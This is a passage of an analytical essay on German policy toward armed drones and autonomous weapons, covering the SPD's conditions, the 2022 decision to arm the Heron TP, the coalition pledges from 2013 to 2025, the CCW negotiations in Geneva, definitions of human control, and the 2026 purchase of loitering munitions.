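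Germany was also planning the Future Combat Air System with France and Spain, in which uncrewed aircraft would accompany a new fighter jet. Delivery was expected between 2035 and 2040, according to the Forum DL21 slides. Those aircraft might face the fast air combat in which Schörnig expected remote control to fail. The SPD group therefore wanted meaningful human control to be a binding requirement from the development stage onwards. Schörnig's argument applied better to this project than to the Heron TP, but the project would have gone ahead whether or not Germany armed its leased drones.

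### The SPD's conditions

The SPD executive set up its working group in March 2021 under the former justice minister Herta Däubler-Gmelin. Its members included politicians, a lawyer, an officer from the soldiers' association and Max Mutschler of the Bonn institute BICC, who reported to the group on arms control. Nobody from PRIF was a member, and the group's list of sources contains no PRIF work.

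On 12 October, two weeks after the federal election, the group reported that Germany could consider arming its drones to protect soldiers on foreign deployments. Two members disagreed, but the whole group backed strict conditions, several of which resemble those Schörnig had proposed.

| The SPD group, 2021 | Schörnig, 2013 and 2014 |
|---|---|
| An explicit ban on extrajudicial killing | The government should explicitly rule out such strikes |
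| No fully automated drones or other autonomous weapons | An international ban on autonomous weapons |
| Crews and decision-makers stationed in the area of deployment | No such proposal |
| Use only where the Bundestag's mandate explicitly provides for it | No such proposal, but states could bind themselves to use armed drones only to protect their own troops |
| International principles for use, with exports only to states that respect them | Stricter export rules and limits on use, range or payload |

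The similarity does not prove that Schörnig influenced the group. The coalition agreements of 2013 and 2018 had already rejected unlawful killings and autonomous weapons, and other researchers had called for export controls. The group could also have taken its ideas on arms control from Mutschler, who was present.

Some of the conditions required little change from the ministry, whose own principles of July 2020 already placed pilots in the area of deployment. SWP (2020) observed that those principles took up SPD demands but already largely applied to the Bundeswehr's unarmed drones and other aircraft. The group went further in one respect, as it wanted the government to draw up and publish a binding concept for the use of armed drones.

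The SPD, the Greens and the liberal FDP then formed a government. In their 2021 coalition agreement, they promised to make it possible to arm the drones during the parliamentary term, under binding and transparent conditions. The Greens had opposed this a year earlier, while the FDP had campaigned for it. *Presseberichte über die Debatte über Bewaffnung von Drohnen auf dem Bundesparteitag*, a press review by Rassbach (2021), reports that the SPD's youth wing attacked the clause at a party congress on 11 December and made the executive agree to discuss it again. One SPD member of parliament considered the question completely open again.

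### The vote after the invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 6 April, the Defence Committee approved the weapons and the Budget Committee released the money. *Germany to get weaponised drones for the first time* (2022), a corrected report by the news agency AFP, says that Germany was paying €152.6 million for 140 missiles to arm the leased Heron TPs, not for 140 drones as AFP first reported. The Bundeswehr would use 60 of the missiles for training and keep 80 for operations. Behörden Spiegel (2025), a newspaper for the public sector, judged that the approval in effect ended the long dispute.

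The ministry wrote to the committee that Russia's attack had changed the security situation in Europe and that the Bundeswehr had to upgrade its equipment without delay, "including in particular the arming of the Heron drones". In its report two years earlier, the ministry had instead argued for armed drones as a way to protect camps and convoys on foreign missions, and the SPD group had tied its consent to that purpose.

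Schörnig had told parliament in 2014 that the Heron TP was practically unusable against an enemy with air defences. Dahlmann made the same point in December 2020, telling DW that enemies would very quickly shoot down such slow drones in a war of national defence. The Heron TP flies at no more than 400 kilometres an hour. Russia has extensive air defences. An armed Heron TP might still be useful well behind the front or after other forces had destroyed those defences, but the ministry did not argue this in the passages AFP quoted from its paper.

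Protecting patrols remained the better argument for these missiles, but the missions it relied on were ending. The Bundeswehr had left Afghanistan in the summer of 2021, and it left Mali in December 2023, a few months before the two-year delivery period for the missiles ended.

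## The coalition pledges to outlaw autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

While German parties argued over arming a few remotely controlled drones, three coalitions in a row promised to work against autonomous weapons. The first promise was part of a compromise on drones. In the 2013 coalition negotiations, the Christian Democrats wanted to buy uncrewed aircraft for reconnaissance and combat, according to Darmstädter Signal (2013), a group of soldiers critical of German defence policy. The SPD disagreed. The parties settled on arms control for armed drones and, in the same sentence, committed Germany to outlawing fully automated weapons. The same month, the CCW states agreed to begin talks on such weapons in 2014, as the defence blog Augen geradeaus! reported in *Anlauf für Verbot ‚von ‚Killer-Robotern‘ in der UN-Waffenkonvention* (2013).

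| Coalition agreement | Weapons covered | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 (CDU, CSU, SPD) | "fully automated weapon systems" that take the decision to use weapons away from humans | to work for "outlawing under international law" |
| 2018 (CDU, CSU, SPD) | autonomous weapons "withdrawn from human control" | to outlaw them worldwide |
| 2021 (SPD, Greens, FDP) | lethal autonomous weapons wholly outside human control | to reject them and actively pursue their international outlawing |
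| 2025 (CDU, CSU, SPD) | none | none |

### What the words cover

The 2013 promise is the most demanding because it includes the words "under international law", which point to a legal rule. The later agreements left those words out. *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle* (Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs 2021) noted that the 2018 wording need not mean a legally binding ban. The German verb *ächten* can mean to prohibit something by treaty or to condemn it. A government could therefore say it had kept its promise if many states signed a non-binding declaration.

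The pledges also cover few weapons. In July 2018 the federal government answered questions from the Greens, then in opposition, in *Regulierung von Autonomen Waffensystemen*. It limited its answers to weapons "conceivable in future" that would remove decisions over life and death entirely from human control. It excluded weapons with only some autonomous functions, such as systems for clearing mines or protecting troops. On this reading the Bundeswehr had no autonomous or even partly autonomous weapons, only remotely controlled and automated ones.

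The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons more broadly, as weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Dahlmann and colleagues at SWP pointed out that this includes MANTIS, a German gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and shells. They thought MANTIS was still under enough human control in many situations, even when it fired by itself. People decide in advance what such a system may shoot at, and it works only in a very limited setting.

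A ban on every weapon that fires by itself would therefore forbid a defence that few people object to, so there is good reason to use a narrower definition. But the word "entirely" makes the German definition too narrow. If an aircraft over Mali attacks the people in the third house without human approval, someone has still launched it and decided where it may fly. A government that wanted such an aircraft could argue that humans had not entirely lost control.

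### The 2025 agreement

The Christian Democrats and the SPD nearly made the promise again in 2025. Their working group's March draft, *Koalitionsverhandlungen CDU, CSU & SPD* (2025), included the goal of outlawing worldwide fully autonomous systems that act completely outside human control. The sentence was in square brackets, which the negotiators apparently used for text they had not yet agreed on, since they also bracketed their rival proposals on conscription. It is unclear which party objected to the sentence on autonomous weapons.

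The foreign and defence chapter of the final agreement, the CDU, CSU and SPD's *Verantwortung für Deutschland*, contains no such sentence. The parties kept only a general commitment to arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament as a long-term goal. The draft had listed uncrewed systems among the technologies they wanted to promote for the Bundeswehr, and the final text added "including combat-capable ones".

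The government nevertheless still opposed autonomous weapons. On 31 March 2026 the defence ministry sent parliament the government's reply to the far-right AfD (Bundesregierung, *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie*, 2026). According to the reply, Germany rejects fully autonomous weapons beyond human control and is working internationally to ban them. It also wants rules for weapons with autonomous functions that remain under human control. "Ban" (*Verbot*) is clearer than "outlaw", and the rules would cover weapons that the government had left out of its answers in 2018.

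The coalition therefore dropped the pledge, although the government kept the aim. A coalition partner can invoke a signed agreement, as the SPD did for years over the Heron TP, but a minister can change a position given in a parliamentary answer without asking anyone.

In 2018 the Greens had asked the government why Germany was not doing more for a ban, but the AfD now complained of a "dogma" of significant human control and asked how German weapons would stay effective against drone swarms too fast for humans to supervise. The ministry replied that there was no such danger, because the Bundeswehr always used AI in accordance with the law and its rules of engagement. It referred back to this reply in three further answers, including one on what the government had learned from the long dispute over armed drones.

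### Germany in Geneva

In his statement to the Defence Committee in June 2014, Schörnig wrote that if Germany wanted to outlaw autonomous weapons, as the first pledge said, it should be more active in the CCW than it had been. He was a little more hopeful about these talks than about limits on armed drones, because no state yet had fully autonomous lethal weapons and "meaningful human control" seemed to be emerging as a common denominator. States still had to settle many details, including definitions and how to verify compliance, and he saw this as a reason to support the process more strongly.

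Schörnig wanted Germany to extend the limits he proposed for armed drones to remotely controlled weapons in general. He expected armed robots on land and at sea to follow those in the air, and the army and the navy to face the same questions soon.

Germany took a leading part in the talks on autonomous weapons. According to the government, the informal working group of 2014 was set up largely on German initiative, and Germany chaired it in 2015 and 2016. In 2016 the member states agreed to set up a formal group of government experts, which began work in 2017. Schörnig had asked for this, but the German initiative had begun before his statement. The measures the government listed in 2018 did not include limits on remotely controlled drones, although the coalition had promised in 2013 to bring such drones into arms control.

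The government also funded an international panel of researchers, iPRAW, which SWP led. The panel presented its findings alongside the Geneva sessions, giving SWP direct access to the negotiators. PRIF's arms control research group later received Foreign Office funding too. But its yearly report on technology and arms control, the CNTR Monitor, first appeared in 2024, long after Germany had settled its approach.

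Germany and France set out that approach in a joint paper in November 2017. They proposed that the CCW states begin with a political declaration that humans must keep effective control over all future lethal autonomous weapons. The states would then exchange more information about their weapons and set up a scientific advisory body. A military code of conduct would follow, but the paper did not propose a treaty.

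The Greens asked how this fitted the pledge. They cited the preventive ban on blinding lasers and the companies and researchers who had called for a similar ban on autonomous weapons. They also asked whether Germany would seek a mandate to negotiate a ban treaty from 2019. The government referred them to an earlier answer about extending the expert group and did not say that it would.

In its defence, the government argued that a ban was not achievable at that point because the member states' interests differed too widely. It wanted options that would encourage every state to take a step, including those that opposed a ban, and it saw the joint paper as a way to bring entrenched sides closer together. It admitted that the talks still fell short of its own political goal. The government's approach was reasonable given the CCW's consensus rule.

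The argument does not explain why Germany did nothing at home. The Greens asked whether the government would outlaw autonomous weapons by national law, which would not have required other states' consent in Geneva. The government saw no need, because the law of war and existing arms control treaties already bound Germany. But no treaty required human control over weapons, as Dahlmann and colleagues pointed out, so the pledge went further than existing law. Germany could have used a national ban to show other states what it meant by an autonomous weapon.

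The government also relied on a rule for European research funding that excluded weapons prohibited by international law. International law did not prohibit autonomous weapons as such, so the rule would not have stopped a project on them. By 2021 the provisional plan for the European Defence Fund had closed this gap by excluding weapons that undermine human control. The government said in 2018 that it had no research projects on lethal autonomous weapons and planned none.

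The cautious approach produced modest results. In 2019 the CCW states agreed on eleven non-binding principles, which affirmed that human-machine interaction was essential. The principles came close to the declaration Germany and France had wanted, but Dahlmann and colleagues considered a binding protocol rather unlikely because the United States and Russia opposed it. In the spring of 2026, almost twelve years after the first talks, the states still had no protocol, and the expert group was working on elements of a legal instrument for the CCW's seventh Review Conference.

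Outside the CCW, Germany endorsed the closing declaration of a summit on responsible military AI in Spain in February 2026. The political declaration was not legally binding, but the government said it would take the contents into account in the relevant German regulations.

### What human control requires

Schörnig got only part of the common denominator he had hoped for. By 2021 Russia and China had both accepted in principle that humans must control autonomous weapons, but Russia wanted each state to decide what this meant. The United States rejected the phrase "human control" and preferred "appropriate human judgment". It argued that autonomous functions could help carry out a commander's intention, while direct manual intervention might hinder it.

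An SWP (2019) study had advised Germany to settle its own definition of human control first, for example in a defence ministry strategy document. The following year the German delegation in Geneva gave a definition that required the operator to know enough about the weapon, the target's surroundings and how the two would affect each other. The operator did not need constant physical control, but should be able to trust that the weapon would act as intended and therefore lawfully.

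The iPRAW panel, which the Foreign Office funded, set a stricter standard. Both the weapon's design and its use had to allow at least one person to understand the situation and intervene. If a drone loses its radio link after launch, its operator may still understand what it will do but can no longer stop it. The drone might then meet the German definition, but it would no longer meet the panel's requirement.

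How much supervision is enough also depends on where the weapon operates and for how long. Dahlmann and colleagues compared a weapon that shoots down missiles on the open sea with one that keeps fighters from crossing a border on land. The second would need closer supervision, because civilians might come near and the situation could change. It is hard to write a rule that lists forbidden machines, as the landmine treaty does, because the supervision needed varies with the setting and engineers can put the same autonomous function into many different weapons.

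By 2026 the defence ministry had a 46-page concept for its use of AI, and the government told the AfD that rules for responsible use were in place. It described these rules in general terms and did not explain how much influence an operator must have over an attack.

### The loitering munitions

In 2026 Germany had to apply these ideas to its own purchase of loitering munitions from Helsing and Stark Defence. The Budget Committee released €540 million for them, about three and a half times the price of the missiles for the Heron TP. The 2025 coalition had also agreed to speed up parliament's part in procurement and recommended raising the value above which contracts need the committee's approval, although an order this large would almost certainly still face scrutiny.

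Helsing's HX-2 munition uses onboard software to find and recognise targets. The company says that the munition can continue an attack without a radio signal and that a human remains involved in all critical decisions. Such a munition can be used in at least two ways. In one, an operator picks out a tank on the video and orders the attack. The signal then fails, and the software keeps the munition on course for that tank. In the other, the signal fails before the operator has chosen a target, and the software searches the area and attacks the first vehicle that matches its description of a tank.

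In the first case, a human has chosen the target. In the second, the munition is an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross definition. The difference may lie in a software setting that nobody can see from outside, which is the verification problem Schörnig raised in 2014.

The government's answers about the software were vague. Asked whether manufacturers had to disclose their source code, it replied that it made provision for key technologies in its contracts. Asked how it would prevent a later update from turning an exported drone into a fully autonomous weapon, it pointed to case-by-case export licensing. A licence depends on the buyer's intentions at the time of export, so it seems unlikely to control an update installed years later.

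The government considered the purchase consistent with its position on autonomous weapons. It distinguished between weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control, and opposed only the last group. Under this classification, Germany can buy the munitions while seeking a ban on fully autonomous weapons, provided that operators choose the targets in practice. The government also called NATO's deterrence, including deterrence with AI-supported loitering munitions, essential for German security. When the AfD asked how the two ministries kept their policies consistent, the government said only that the responsible units worked closely together.

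### Whether the forecast came true

Weapons have become more autonomous since 2014, as Schörnig predicted, but largely for a different reason. He expected air combat to drive the change, because remote control is too slow for it. In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio link between drones and their pilots, so commands may not arrive. Manufacturers have responded with software that can guide a drone through the last part of its flight without its pilot.

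Jamming gives armies a reason to automate even the cheap, slow drones they use in large numbers, so the danger is broader than his argument suggested. He had expected armies to automate mainly advanced combat aircraft.

Jamming does not make autonomy inevitable. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and which radio jamming cannot block. The cable limits the drone's range and may snag or break, but in many attacks it keeps a human in charge until impact. Even where a radio link fails, software can follow a target that a human has chosen, which is different from choosing the target itself.

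Dickow's 2014 warning about computers that sort information for commanders also holds up well, and it applies even without air combat or jamming. Dahlmann and colleagues described an American command system designed to combine data from all the armed forces, warn of threats and suggest responses, leaving human decisions a much smaller role. Critics of strict human control were already arguing that commanders receive so much filtered information that demanding unfiltered judgement goes too far.

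The evidence gives less support to Schörnig's claim that armed drones are the first step towards autonomous weapons. The war in Ukraine created the demand for jam-resistant munitions, and nothing suggests that Germany bought them because it had armed the Heron TP. If Germany had refused the drone's missiles in 2022, it would still have faced an opponent with jammers and large numbers of drones.

Schörnig's distrust of official promises is harder to judge. Germany still promises that humans will decide over life and death, and the Bundeswehr is not known to have broken that promise. But the government said in 2018 that it had no partly autonomous weapons, and by 2026 it considered AI-supported weapons necessary. The promise has not yet been tested on the uncrewed fighter aircraft that Schörnig had in mind. In 2021 Germany, France and Spain had not yet agreed how independently the aircraft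 in their Future Combat Air System should be allowed to act, and the 2025 coalition promised to continue the project.
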